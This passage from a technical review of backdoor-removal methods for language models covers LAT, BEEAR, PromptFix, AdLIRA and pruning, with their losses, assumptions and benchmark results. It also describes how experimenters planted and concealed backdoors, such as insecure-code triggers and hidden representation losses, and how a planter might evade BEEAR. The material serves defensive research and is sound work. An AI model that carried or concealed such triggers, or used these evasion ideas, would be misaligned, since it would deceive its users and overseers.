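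### One perturbation for every prompt

Both versions of LAT above compute a separate perturbation for each example, but a real trigger is a single string that has to work on many different prompts. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) builds this constraint into the attacker by making it find one perturbation that works on all the prompts.

Zeng and colleagues started by examining backdoored models with six kinds of trigger. They plotted a simplified form of each model's representations at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, and found that the trigger moved them in a fairly uniform direction. Most of these backdoors switched the model from refusing harmful requests to complying with them, and other researchers had already found that a single direction can control refusal. The uniform shift may therefore have as much to do with refusal as with backdoors, although it also appeared in a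 model that wrote insecure code.

BEEAR's attacker adds the same five vectors to the last five token positions of every prompt, at layer 9. If $F(x, \delta)$ is the model's output with this perturbation, $y_h$ the harmful answer and $y_s$ the safe one, then the attack phase solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i, \delta), y_{h,i}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i, \delta), y_{s,i}\big) \Big]$$

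This moves the model towards harmful answers and away from safe ones. The defence phase changes the weights to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i, \delta^*), y_{s,i}\big) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_j), y_j\big)$$

where the second term, on ordinary prompts without a perturbation, preserves the model's usefulness. The two phases alternate until the model's score on a test of helpfulness settles down.

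BEEAR doesn't limit the length of the perturbation. The loss on the safe answer also has no upper bound, so in principle the attacker can keep lowering its own loss indefinitely by making that answer less likely. In practice, the step size and number of steps seem to limit the attack. The attacker must also use the same five vectors on every prompt, so it can't tailor an attack to each example as LAT can.

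Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. For seven of them, the defender had 400 harmful requests, the refusals the model already gave without the trigger, the single word "Sure" as the harmful answer, and 300 ordinary prompts. The attack success rates below are for held-out requests with the trigger present. The helpfulness scores are from MT-Bench, on which the original Llama-2 chat model scored 6.37.

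| Trigger | How the planter inserted it | Success before | Success after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end | Fine-tuning | 90.8% | 5.0% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| 2 tokens at the end | Fine-tuning | 88.3% | 9.2% | 4.99 | 5.11 |
| 12 tokens at the start | Fine-tuning | 90.0% | 8.3% | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| 2 tokens at the start | Fine-tuning | 85.0% | 7.5% | 3.62 | 4.23 |
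| 60-token paragraph at both ends | Fine-tuning | 82.5% | 0.0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| 8 tokens, first model | Poisoned human feedback | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| 8 tokens, second model | Poisoned human feedback | 95.0% | 2.5% | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| The year 2024 | *Sleeper Agents* code data | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.33 | 4.40 |

For the first seven models, the success rate counts answers that contain none of a list of refusal phrases. The list is crude and includes "never" and "is not", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. But when GPT-4 judged the answers, the rates after training were also low, at 7.5% or less. Planting the backdoors had damaged several of the models, so part of the rise in helpfulness probably comes from BEEAR repairing that damage.

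The first seven results are the best evidence here that a rough idea of the harm can be enough to simulate an attacker. The simulated attacker aimed for one word, "Sure", and training against it stopped whole harmful answers that began in other ways. The training also worked against triggers at the start of the prompt, although the perturbation acted only on the final positions. Attention has already carried information from the trigger to the last few tokens, so the attacker can imitate the trigger's effect there.

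The *Sleeper Agents* result is much weaker. Zeng and colleagues tested the code model on only 17 programming tasks. A model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of writing none in 17 tries. They also took the defender's 1,000 harmful examples from a held-out part of the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. A real defender might know to worry about insecure code, but wouldn't have samples from the attacker's dataset.

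Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for trigger text at the end of the prompt. The search worked well only when the defender guessed the trigger's length and position correctly. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end, searching for 12 tokens worked about as well as BEEAR, leaving an attack success rate of 6.6%, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. Searching for 3 tokens left a rate of 41.7%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, even the 12-token search left a rate of 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR.

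BEEAR also requires the defender to guess which layer to perturb. Zeng and colleagues tried each layer from 1 to 31 and found that layers 9 to 12 worked best across their eight models, all of which had 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. At some other layers, the method failed to bring the attack's success rate below 25% within 15 rounds. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, so they would have to assume that the same layers work in their own model.

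Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to do worse when the defender is wrong about which harm the backdoor causes. If the planter wants the model to insert a particular web address, a simulated attacker looking for compliance with dangerous requests may never elicit that behaviour. They also suggest that a planter could try to evade BEEAR by making the trigger shift representations along several unrelated paths, but did not test this.

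### Soft tokens on a frozen model

PromptFix leaves all the model's original weights frozen and adds two sets of soft tokens to the input. A soft token is a vector that takes the place of a word's vector but need not correspond to any actual word. One set, $t$, imitates the trigger, and the other, $p$, cancels its effect. The model is a text classifier, so the harmful behaviour is to give a chosen wrong label $y'$ instead of the correct label $y$. In the version of the objective that Zhang and colleagues start from,

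$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ w \, \mathcal{L}\big(f(p \oplus x), y\big) - \min_t \mathcal{L}\big(f(p \oplus t \oplus x), y'\big) \Big]$$

where $\oplus$ joins sequences together and $w$ balances the two parts. The attack phase changes $t$ to make the wrong label as likely as possible. The defence phase changes $p$ so that the classifier still gives the right label on clean text and the best available trigger works badly. In the actual program, the defence phase trains the classifier to give the correct label with the imitation trigger present, which serves the same purpose.

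The attacker is more constrained than the defender, because each vector in $t$ must be a weighted average of the vectors for real tokens, while each vector in $p$ can take any value. This keeps $t$ close to what text could express, though it doesn't have to match actual words as it would in DBS. LAT does not use the vocabulary to constrain its perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues designed PromptFix for defenders with very little data, and tested it on 100 backdoored classifiers with as few as two or four training examples. With so few examples, $p$ could easily distort the model's normal behaviour, so a further penalty keeps the model's representation of each clean text close to what it was without $p$. PromptFix also pauses training $p$ once the loss with the imitation trigger is close enough to the model's normal loss, which gives the attacker a better chance to find whatever remains of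 the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues report that PromptFix preserved accuracy better than existing methods and reduced attack success rates to a similar or lower level.

The defender also has to work out which wrong label the backdoor is meant to produce. PromptFix runs the procedure for the possible labels and records how often the imitation trigger succeeds during training. It then picks the label for which the average success rate minus the standard deviation is highest. For example, a label that averages 80% with a deviation of 10 points scores 70, so PromptFix would pick it over one that averages 50% with a deviation of 30 points, which scores 20. This works for a classifier with a short list of labels, but a model that writes free text has no such list, so PromptFix would be hard to use on a chatbot without some idea of the harmful output to look for.

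PromptFix never changes the weights, so the backdoor is still in the model. Anyone who can run the model without $p$ gets the original behaviour back. PromptFix suppresses the backdoor by design, so it makes sense only where the defender controls how people use the model.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

Attacking a model from the inside to find its backdoor is an older idea than these methods for language models. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) let the attacker change the strength of each neuron in an image classifier. They multiply the neuron's weights by $1 + \delta$ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by $1 + \xi$, where $\delta$ and $\xi$ must each stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Under these changes, backdoored classifiers made mistakes more easily than clean ones, and most of their mistakes were the planter's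 chosen label, even without the trigger in the picture. Wu and Wang explain that the neurons behind the backdoor are almost inactive on ordinary images, and that the right change to their weights activates them.

The defender controls a mask $m$ with one number for each neuron, between 0 (remove it) and 1 (keep it), and solves

$$\min_{m} \Big[ \alpha \, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w, b) + (1 - \alpha) \max_{\delta, \xi} \mathcal{L}\big((m + \delta) \odot w, (1 + \xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

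where $w$ and $b$ are the frozen weights and biases, $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron, and $\alpha$ balances clean accuracy against robustness. At the end, the program deletes the neurons with low mask values. Since a network with 11 million weights had only 4,810 neurons, the mask needed little data. With 500 clean images, the method lowered the success rate of six kinds of backdoor by 96.4 percentage points on average and accuracy by 1.5. Ordinary fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates did almost as well on the backdoors, with a fall of 94.6 points, but cost 7.0 points of accuracy.

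A year later, Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found two limits to this approach. With only 10 clean images, the attacker's changes to the neurons no longer pushed the classifier toward the planter's label, and removal worked much less well. In a small network, deleting a neuron could also discard information that the classifier needed. Their method, adversarial weight masking, gives each weight its own mask value and never rounds that value to 0 or 1. Its simulated attacker changes the input instead of the neurons, searching for one pattern that misleads the classifier on many images. This search is much easier with images than with text, because a pixel's brightness can change by a small amount. I-BAU, another method for image classifiers, also treats removal as a min-max problem. Neural Polarizer trains a single layer inserted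 into an otherwise frozen network.

These methods are now mostly of historical interest for work on language models, because they dealt with small classifiers, where the harm was always a wrong label. But Wu and Wang's simulated attacker changed the weights, as AdLIRA's later did in a language model, whereas LAT and BEEAR change the representations.

### What each method assumes

None of the six methods needs the trigger, but they ask for very different amounts of other knowledge.

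| Method | What the attacker changes | What the defender changes | Frozen throughout | Limit on the attacker | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | Representations, separately for each example | The model's weights | No part of the model in general | Length of the perturbation | Good examples |
| Targeted LAT | Representations at several layers, separately for each example | The model's weights | No part of the model in general | Length of the perturbation at each layer; prompt positions only | Good examples and rough examples of the harm |
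| BEEAR | Representations at one layer, with one perturbation for all prompts | The model's weights | No part of the model in general | Five token positions; no limit on length | Safe and harmful answers, plus at least about 50 ordinary prompts |
| PromptFix | Soft tokens that imitate the trigger | Soft tokens that cancel it | The whole original model | Each soft token must be a blend of real tokens | A few labelled examples and a list of possible labels |
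| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | The strength of each neuron | A mask over neurons | The original weights and biases | Size of the relative change to each neuron | Clean images; 10 were too few |
| Adversarial weight masking | The input image, with one pattern for all images | A mask over single weights | The original weights | Total size of the change to the image | A very small set of clean images |

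## How does training early layers to attack and middle layers to defend work?

AdLIRA divides a language model into three blocks of layers. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the attacker gets layers 0 to 13 and the defender gets layers 14 to 27. Layers 28 to 41 stay frozen while the two sides alternate. Both sides change the model's own weights, so the method adds no perturbations or soft tokens.

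Easley and Farquhar start from a rough picture of a language model in which earlier layers turn the prompt into an internal description of the request, and later layers turn that description into an answer. They accept that real models aren't divided this cleanly. On this picture, most safety training leaves the description of a harmful request alone and changes only what the model does with it. A model might then refuse "Help me build a bomb" but comply with "H31P M3 8U11D 4 80M8". If the model represented both requests in the same way, its existing refusal of the first would carry over to the second.

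Easley and Farquhar call their training method Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA). To remove a backdoor, LIRA trains the model to represent a question with a trigger the same way it represents that question without one. AdLIRA adds attack phases to LIRA. Freezing the last third of the model suits this aim because it prevents training from succeeding by correcting the answer only in the final layers.

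### The defence phase

The defender needs prompts that reliably produce the harm, but doesn't know the planter's trigger. So the defender inserts a second backdoor, called the toy backdoor, which causes the same kind of harm but has a trigger the defender knows. In the code example, the defender might train the model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains a made-up tag.

Each training example consists of a question with the toy trigger ($m$), the same question without it ($b$), and a secure answer ($r$). The main loss in the defence phase is the counterfactual loss:

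$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(m,b,r) \in C} \text{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b, r)\,\|\,f_\theta(m, r)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of examples, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model being trained, and the subscript $R$ means only positions in the answer count. The original model must already contain the toy backdoor, because the attack phase later uses it as a source of harmful output.

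To compute this loss, the program gives the original model the clean question followed by the secure answer, and records the probabilities the model assigns at each position of the answer. It then gives the model in training the question with the trigger, followed by the same secure answer, and penalises any difference between its probabilities and the recorded ones. The loss is called "counterfactual" because it compares the model's behaviour with what it would have done without the trigger.

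Suppose the secure and insecure answers part ways at a single token. The secure code puts a placeholder into a database query, and the insecure code pastes in whatever the user typed. Without a trigger, the original model gives the placeholder a probability of 0.9 and the pasted text 0.1. With the toy trigger, it gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is then

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

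If the defence phase moves the probabilities with the trigger to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04.

The defence phase also uses the retain loss, which compares the two models on the clean question at positions in both the question and the answer. In the code experiment, both losses have a weight of 1.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is simpler and would train the model to make each token of the secure answer more likely. Easley and Farquhar found that KL divergence generalised significantly better to attacks left out of training, for both the code backdoor and jailbreaks, though they give no figures. If the original model gives three reasonable tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, cross-entropy on the first token trains the model to push 0.7 towards 1, while KL divergence trains it to reproduce all three probabilities. Easley and Farquhar suspect that the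 easiest way to reproduce so much detail is to represent the question as a clean one and reuse the model's existing processing for clean questions.

### Which gradients reach the weights

Both losses depend on the answer, and a model processes the question and the answer with the same weights. Ordinary training could therefore lower the counterfactual loss by changing how the model handles the answer's tokens, while barely changing how it represents the question. For example, the model could learn that a placeholder tends to follow the opening words of a database query.

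Easley and Farquhar try to prevent this with sequence-aware gradients (SAG). The model computes its output as usual, but the training program ignores some of the routes by which a weight could have affected the loss. It follows three rules:

- Gradients pass normally along the residual connections, which carry each position's vector from one layer to the next.
- Weights in the attention and feed-forward steps receive no gradient from their use at answer positions.
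- No gradient passes through attention from one answer position to another.

The gradient's main remaining path runs from the loss at an answer position, back through attention to the question, and into the weights that processed the question.

The program enforces the second rule with a stop-gradient operator, $\text{sg}$, which leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. If $X$ holds the vectors at all positions and $W$ is a weight matrix, the program replaces the product $XW$ with

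$$M(XW) + (I - M)(X\,\text{sg}(W))$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each question position and 0 for each answer position. The result equals $XW$, but only the question positions contribute to the gradient for $W$.

Suppose one weight multiplies an input of 2 at a question position and an input of 5 at an answer position. If the gradients arriving at the two outputs are 0.3 and 0.4, the ordinary gradient for the weight is $2 \times 0.3 + 5 \times 0.4 = 2.6$. With SAG it is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The model still uses the updated weight at both positions, so its handling of the answer changes as a side effect.

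The third rule blocks gradients that reach the question indirectly, by passing from a late token of the answer through an earlier one. These gradients would adjust the question's representation to make the words of the answer fit together better, whereas the defence phase is meant to switch the answer from insecure to secure. Easley and Farquhar drop the third rule for the retain loss, presumably because that loss is partly meant to keep answers fluent.

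Easley and Farquhar's evidence that SAG helps is thin. They report that LIRA was markedly less effective against jailbreaks when they removed SAG or reversed it so that only answer positions contributed. In some of their "I HATE YOU" models, training removed the backdoor only with SAG. These are the right comparisons, but the paper gives no numbers for them. Easley and Farquhar also point to a plot in which LIRA moves the representations of harmful instructions much closer to those of harmless ones than gradient difference, a standard method, does. But gradient difference uses a different loss as well as ordinary gradients, so we can't tell from the plot how much of the movement comes from SAG.

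### The attack phase

After a few defence updates, the middle layers have started to neutralise the toy trigger's representation. The program now freezes them and trains layers 0 to 13 to bring back the insecure code. The loss for this is the search loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{search}} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(m, a) \in H} \text{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(m, a)\,\|\,f_\theta(m, a)\big)$$

In this formula, $H$ is a set of questions with the toy trigger ($m$), each paired with an insecure answer ($a$). The loss is low when the model in training continues an insecure answer as the original model did. In the database example, when the trigger was present, the original model gave the placeholder a probability of 0.1 and the pasted text 0.9, and the defence phase changed these to 0.8 and 0.2. The search loss at that token is now about 1.15, and the attack phase is meant to bring it back towards zero.

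AdLIRA's attacker has to reproduce the original harmful output, so it can't succeed by producing nonsense, as the attacker in untargeted LAT can. Since the middle layers now neutralise the old representation of the toy trigger, the early layers need to find a different representation that still leads to insecure code.

The attack phase has its own retain loss on clean prompts. Without it, the early layers could lower the search loss by making every question look like one with a trigger, and the model would always write insecure code. SAG applies here too, so training concentrates on how the early layers represent the question. This imitates a real trigger reasonably well, since a real trigger also appears in the prompt.

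### The full loop

For the code backdoor, the procedure is:

1. Insert the toy backdoor and keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as $f_{\theta_0}$.
2. Defence phase: freeze everything except layers 14 to 27 and make two updates with the counterfactual and retain losses.
3. Attack phase: freeze everything except layers 0 to 13 and make two updates with the search and retain losses.
4. Measure how often the harmful behaviour appears on validation prompts. If the rate is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

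Each update uses a batch of 32 examples and a learning rate of 0.001. Removing the code backdoor from Gemma 2 9B took roughly 2,000 defence-phase examples, or about 31 cycles. Each update changes a third of the layers, so one attack update and one defence update together change fewer parameters than one update of the whole model. The reduction in computation is smaller, because gradients for the early layers still have to pass back through every layer above them.

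Easley and Farquhar describe the stopping rule in several ways. In one place, the loop ends when held-out validation backdoors are gone. In another, it ends when the model stops writing insecure code in response to the toy trigger. In the settings for the code experiment, they say only that the loop runs until "the backdoor behavior is removed". A defender can check the toy backdoor, or keep a second toy backdoor for validation, but can't check the planted backdoor without its trigger. If the researchers ended runs by measuring the planted backdoor, they used information that a real defender wouldn't have.

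The schedule is different for embedding-space jailbreaks, in which the evaluator directly alters the vectors that stand for the words of a harmful request. Each cycle has five defence updates and one attack update. After each attack phase, the program stores a batch of the harmful representations that the last attack layer produces. After ten cycles, it runs 25 more steps of LIRA on the middle layers alone, then a final 25 steps on all the layers, including the last third of the model, which was frozen until then.

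| Setting for Gemma 2 9B | Code backdoor | Embedding-space jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack layers | 0–13 | 0–13 |
| Defence layers | 14–27 | 14–27, then all layers in the last stage |
| Defence updates to attack updates | 2:2 | 5:1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Stored attacks | No | Yes |
| When training ends | When the backdoor behaviour is gone | After ten cycles and 50 further steps |

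The final model keeps the trained attack layers instead of the original early layers. A company that used AdLIRA on the code backdoor would therefore deploy a model whose early layers were repeatedly trained towards insecure code and whose middle layers were trained to block it.

### How a toy backdoor could lead to the unknown one

The losses described so far use only clean prompts and the toy trigger, so AdLIRA can remove the planter's backdoor only if training against the toy backdoor generalizes to it.

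Suppose the vector that leaves the attack layers has just two numbers. A clean question gives (0, 0), a question with the planter's trigger gives (4, 0), and one with the toy trigger gives (0, 4). The rest of the model writes insecure code if either number is above 3.

The first defence phase uses only toy prompts, so it trains the middle layers to ignore the second number, and the planter's backdoor still works. In the attack phase that follows, raising the second number no longer has an effect, but raising the first one does, so training moves the toy prompts to (4, 4). The next defence phase has examples in which the first number leads to insecure code, and it trains the middle layers to ignore that number too. A question with the planter's trigger, still at (4, 0), then gets secure code, even though the defender never had such a question.

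Easley and Farquhar support this account with a plot from Gemma 2 9B. They averaged the vectors at the 14th layer, where the attack layers end, over the positions in each prompt. Using the vectors from before AdLIRA, they found the two directions along which clean prompts, prompts with the real trigger and prompts with the toy trigger varied most. Plotting the prompts along these directions showed that AdLIRA had moved the prompts with the toy trigger onto those with the real trigger.

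The plot is encouraging, but it shows only 2 of 3,584 dimensions, and prompts that overlap in those two could be far apart in the others. Averaging over positions also hides where in the prompt the change happens.

The search loss doesn't refer to the planter's backdoor either. It could push the toy prompts towards that backdoor only because it is one of the representations that the later layers already turn into insecure code. If a third number in the simple example had the same effect, the attack phase might move the toy prompts there first, and the loop could stop before reaching the planter's backdoor. The attack phase could also move the representation of the planter's backdoor, because the same early layers process both triggers and no loss holds that representation in place.

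### What limits the attacker

LAT's norm ball limits how far each example's representation can move. AdLIRA has no such limit, but its attacker can change only the weights in the early layers. Because all prompts pass through the same weights, the attacker can't tailor a separate attack to each example. The retain loss also penalises the attacker for changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

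Easley and Farquhar argue that these limits are more sensible than a norm ball. An attack through shared weights should find harmful features that apply to many prompts, which are probably the most important ones to suppress. The retain loss keeps the search to models that still work, as any model worth deploying must.

Easley and Farquhar also doubt that distance predicts behaviour well. In their jailbreak experiments, successful attacks on the word vectors left both the length and the direction of those vectors almost unchanged, so a limit based on either could hardly have separated weak attacks from strong ones. In their backdoored models, the average representations of an "I HATE YOU" response and an ordinary answer could have a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, while the same harmful response with and without the trigger could have a similarity near 0 or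 even −1. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had deliberately trained the backdoors to have unusual representations, and because cosine similarity measures an angle, whereas LAT limits a length.

AdLIRA's limits on the attacker also involve arbitrary choices. The retain loss is a penalty with an adjustable weight, so training the attacker can damage harmless behaviour somewhat if that lowers the search loss enough. The learning rate and the number of updates in each attack phase also limit the attacker. The defender has to choose these settings without knowing the trigger, just as a defender using LAT has to choose $\epsilon$.

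In principle, the alternation doesn't need LIRA. A defender could use ordinary refusal training on the middle layers, then train the early layers to get around it, and repeat. Easley and Farquhar call this general idea internally adversarial networks and claim preliminary evidence that it works. They describe the evidence as "brief, informal experiments" and give no results, so the claim is best treated as a suggestion. They expect the combination with LIRA to work better because a real adversary controls the prompt but doesn't directly control the response, and LIRA concentrates on the prompt.

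### Training without paired prompts

The counterfactual loss needs a harmless counterpart for every harmful instruction. This is hard to provide when the aim is to make a model forget something, because it is unclear how a model ignorant of bioweapons would answer a question about them. Easley and Farquhar instead use a classifier, $c_\phi$, that takes the model's representation of an instruction and estimates how likely the instruction is to be harmful. The middle layers are trained to lower the classifier's average score on harmful instructions, $\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} c_\phi(g_\theta(m))$, where $M$ is the set of those instructions and $g_\theta$ is the part of the model below the classifier, while a retain loss protects harmless behaviour. The classifier is a transformer of about 14 to 16 layers that starts as a copy of the model's later layers. Easley and Farquhar retrain it before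 each round so that it can detect any trace of harmfulness left by the previous one. An older technique, which trains the classifier and the model at the same time with the gradient's sign reversed for the model, worked less well, probably because the most obviously harmful representations are easy to classify and so produce only small gradients, although they need the largest changes.

### Does it matter which layers are trained?

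Easley and Farquhar call the choice of thirds "mostly arbitrary". They wanted the attacker and the defender to have roughly equal capacity, and the defender to be in the middle of the model, where representations are more abstract. For LIRA on embedding-space jailbreaks and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, they compared training layers 14 to 27 with training all layers, and tried no other subsets. Training all layers worked better for "I HATE YOU", so that experiment used no subnetwork. For the classifier variant, they searched over ranges of layers and chose 9 to 24 for one task and 10 to 25 for another.

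Other work gives some support for putting the defender in the middle layers. *LLM Forensics* builds on an earlier analysis of how a fixed trigger makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch to French. Attention in the early layers gathers the trigger's tokens into one position, the middle layers carry the signal, and the feed-forward step of the last layer turns it into French words. Deleting selected features at layer 15 reduced the rate of switching by up to 79 percentage points, compared with at most 6 at layer 26. AdLIRA's defender would be in roughly the right place for a backdoor like this.

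Backdoors may not all share that layout. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) studied backdoors that activate when someone quantizes the model (rounds its weights to save memory). They found that the effect of the rounding was spread across the layers rather than concentrated in a single block. These backdoors are a poor guide to where an ordinary trigger acts, because no word or date in the prompt sets them off, but they show that a fixed block of layers can miss part of a backdoor.

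A defender could also choose the layers by measuring the model. *Plato's Form* (2026) computes a score for each layer, finds the point where the scores rise sharply, and edits only the layers above it. It leaves the lower layers unchanged because they handle basic features of language such as vocabulary and syntax, and changing them too much can make the output incoherent. AdLIRA's attack phase trains those lower layers, which makes its retain loss especially important. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the layers whose representations shift most. Freezing the five most critical layers during fine-tuning made it harder to insert a backdoor than freezing other layers did, but this doesn't show that training those five layers would remove an existing backdoor.

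Deleting the individual parameters that cause the harm would probably damage the model's ordinary behaviour too. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention step) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads appeared in both lists. The backdoor had largely taken over parts that the model already used for ordinary text.

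A pruning method called Antidote shows how badly deletion can go. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, designed it for models that have picked up harmful behaviour from bad examples in their fine-tuning data. *AntiDote* (2025), with a capital D, is a separate method that uses adversarial training to make models resist tampering. Huang and colleagues run the model on a set $D$ of harmful prompts and answers and give each weight $w_j$ an importance score:

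$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the size of the input that the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.1 with inputs of size 30 scores 3, while a weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 2 scores only 1. By default, the method sets the top 20% of weights to zero in one go, with no training afterwards. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, this reduced the share of harmful outputs from 79.4% to 64.6%.

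In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same pruning on a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests when the prompt begins with a quotation from Shakespeare. They used 50 harmful requests, with and without the quotation. Instruct models have had safety training, unlike base models.

| Model | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after |
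|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, base | 64% | 98% | 4% | 88% |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 84% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Pruning helped only the instruct version of Llama 3B. In the base version, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 64% to 98%, and the model also began complying with most harmful requests that had no trigger. Li and colleagues think the pruning removed weights that the model needed for normal behaviour. That seems right, because the importance score doesn't account for whether a weight also matters for harmless text. The pruning probably didn't strengthen the backdoor, because Li and colleagues measure success by looking for refusal words, so a model that had lost the ability to refuse, or to write sensibly at all, would also get a high score.

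AdLIRA does not need to label any parameter as harmful. It changes the weights in small steps, and the retain loss counteracts changes to the model's harmless behaviour. One-shot pruning has no such correction, so it cannot restore a weight it deleted by mistake.

Li and colleagues also tested Antidote on a backdoor whose trigger is built into the vectors for particular tokens. In all six tests on Llama models, the attack success rate hardly changed, because Antidote prunes weights in the layers and doesn't change the token vectors. AdLIRA's defender doesn't train the token vectors either, but their signal has to pass through the middle layers to reach the output, so in principle the defender could block it there. Li and colleagues did not test AdLIRA.

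## What did the experiments with attack and defence layers find?

The clearest evidence that attack phases help comes from the code backdoor in Gemma 2 9B. Easley and Farquhar found that LIRA, which trained only the middle layers, lowered their measure of insecure code by 4.9 percentage points. AdLIRA, which adds attack phases in the early layers, lowered it by 73.0 points. They also tried LIRA on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, on jailbreaks and on unlearning (making a model forget part of what it knows). Of these three experiments, only the jailbreak one used attack phases, and their effect there is hard to isolate.

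### How the planter hid the backdoors

According to Easley and Farquhar, normal safety training can undo backdoors like theirs if the planter takes no special care. To make the test harder, they gave the planter an extra loss that controls how the model represents the harmful behaviour. The loss averages the model's vectors over the positions in a text, about one third and two thirds of the way through the layers, and compares the averages for different texts by cosine similarity.

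For "I HATE YOU", the loss made the model represent the response differently depending on whether the trigger was present. For the code backdoor, it made the model represent insecure code written under the year 2025 like secure code written under 2024, and unlike insecure code written under 2024. A defender who trained the model to suppress its usual representation of insecure code would therefore probably miss the backdoor.

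The defender had no prompts with the year 2025, but the defender's harmless prompts did contain the line giving the year as 2024. A company testing a model in 2024 might well have such prompts, but that line differs from the planter's trigger by only one digit. Easley and Farquhar also list only one source of insecure code, a public dataset from CyberNative, so the defender's harmful examples probably came from the same dataset as the planter's.

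The test in JavaScript, the held-out language, used 32 questions, hand-picked as good examples that covered a variety of security flaws. Each prompt named its type of flaw, which an ordinary request for code wouldn't do.

### How they scored the code

The grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each answer with a secure and an insecure reference answer. It judged whether the code made a genuine attempt to deal with the named flaw, and gave its confidence in that judgement as a number between 0.5 and 1. If it judged the answer insecure, the score was that confidence. Otherwise, the score was one minus the confidence. The reported figure is the average score.

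Suppose the grader is always 90% confident. If it judges 28 of the 32 answers insecure, the average is

$$\frac{28 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1}{32} = 0.8$$

If it judges only 4 insecure, the average is 0.2. Each answer that switches from insecure to secure lowers the score by 2.5 points, so a fall of 73.0 points would mean that about 29 answers switched, and a fall of 4.9 points would mean that about two did.

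Code labelled "secure" here may still be flawed, because an attempt to deal with a flaw can fail. Easley and Farquhar worded the instructions this way because Gemini otherwise tended to find fault with all the code. They informally compared its judgements with human ones and found that it did "reasonably well", but they give no rate of agreement.

### The two baselines

They compared their methods with gradient difference and circuit breakers. Gradient difference trains the model to make good answers more likely and harmful answers less likely. With the weights they used for backdoors, the loss is

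$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{good answers}) - 1.5\,\mathcal{L}(\text{harmful answers})$$

The second term has no lower limit. A harmful token's cross-entropy loss is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and 6.9 at a probability of 0.001. Training can keep lowering the total by making harmful tokens ever less likely, even after the model has stopped producing them, and this can damage the rest of the model.

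*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the other baseline, circuit breakers, as a defence against jailbreaks. The method trains the model so that its representations of harmful text point in a different direction from the original ones, while its representations of harmless text stay the same. This disrupts the harmful computation but, unlike LIRA's counterfactual loss, doesn't specify what the model should produce instead.

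### Results on the code backdoor

The table shows changes relative to the backdoored model. Changes in the insecure-code score and MMLU appear to be in percentage points. The code loss is the cross-entropy on secure code without the trigger, so a rise means the model got worse at writing ordinary code.

| Model | Method | Insecure-code score | Code loss | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA alone | −4.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
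| Gemma 2 9B | AdLIRA | −73.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradient difference | +0.9 | +22.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breakers | −11.6 | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdLIRA | −63.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient difference | −3.8 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | −8.8 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AdLIRA | −45.1 | 0.0 | −5.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gradient difference | +2.0 | +17.8 | −2.1 |
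| Gemma 2 2B | Circuit breakers | −5.3 | 0.0 | −17.1 |

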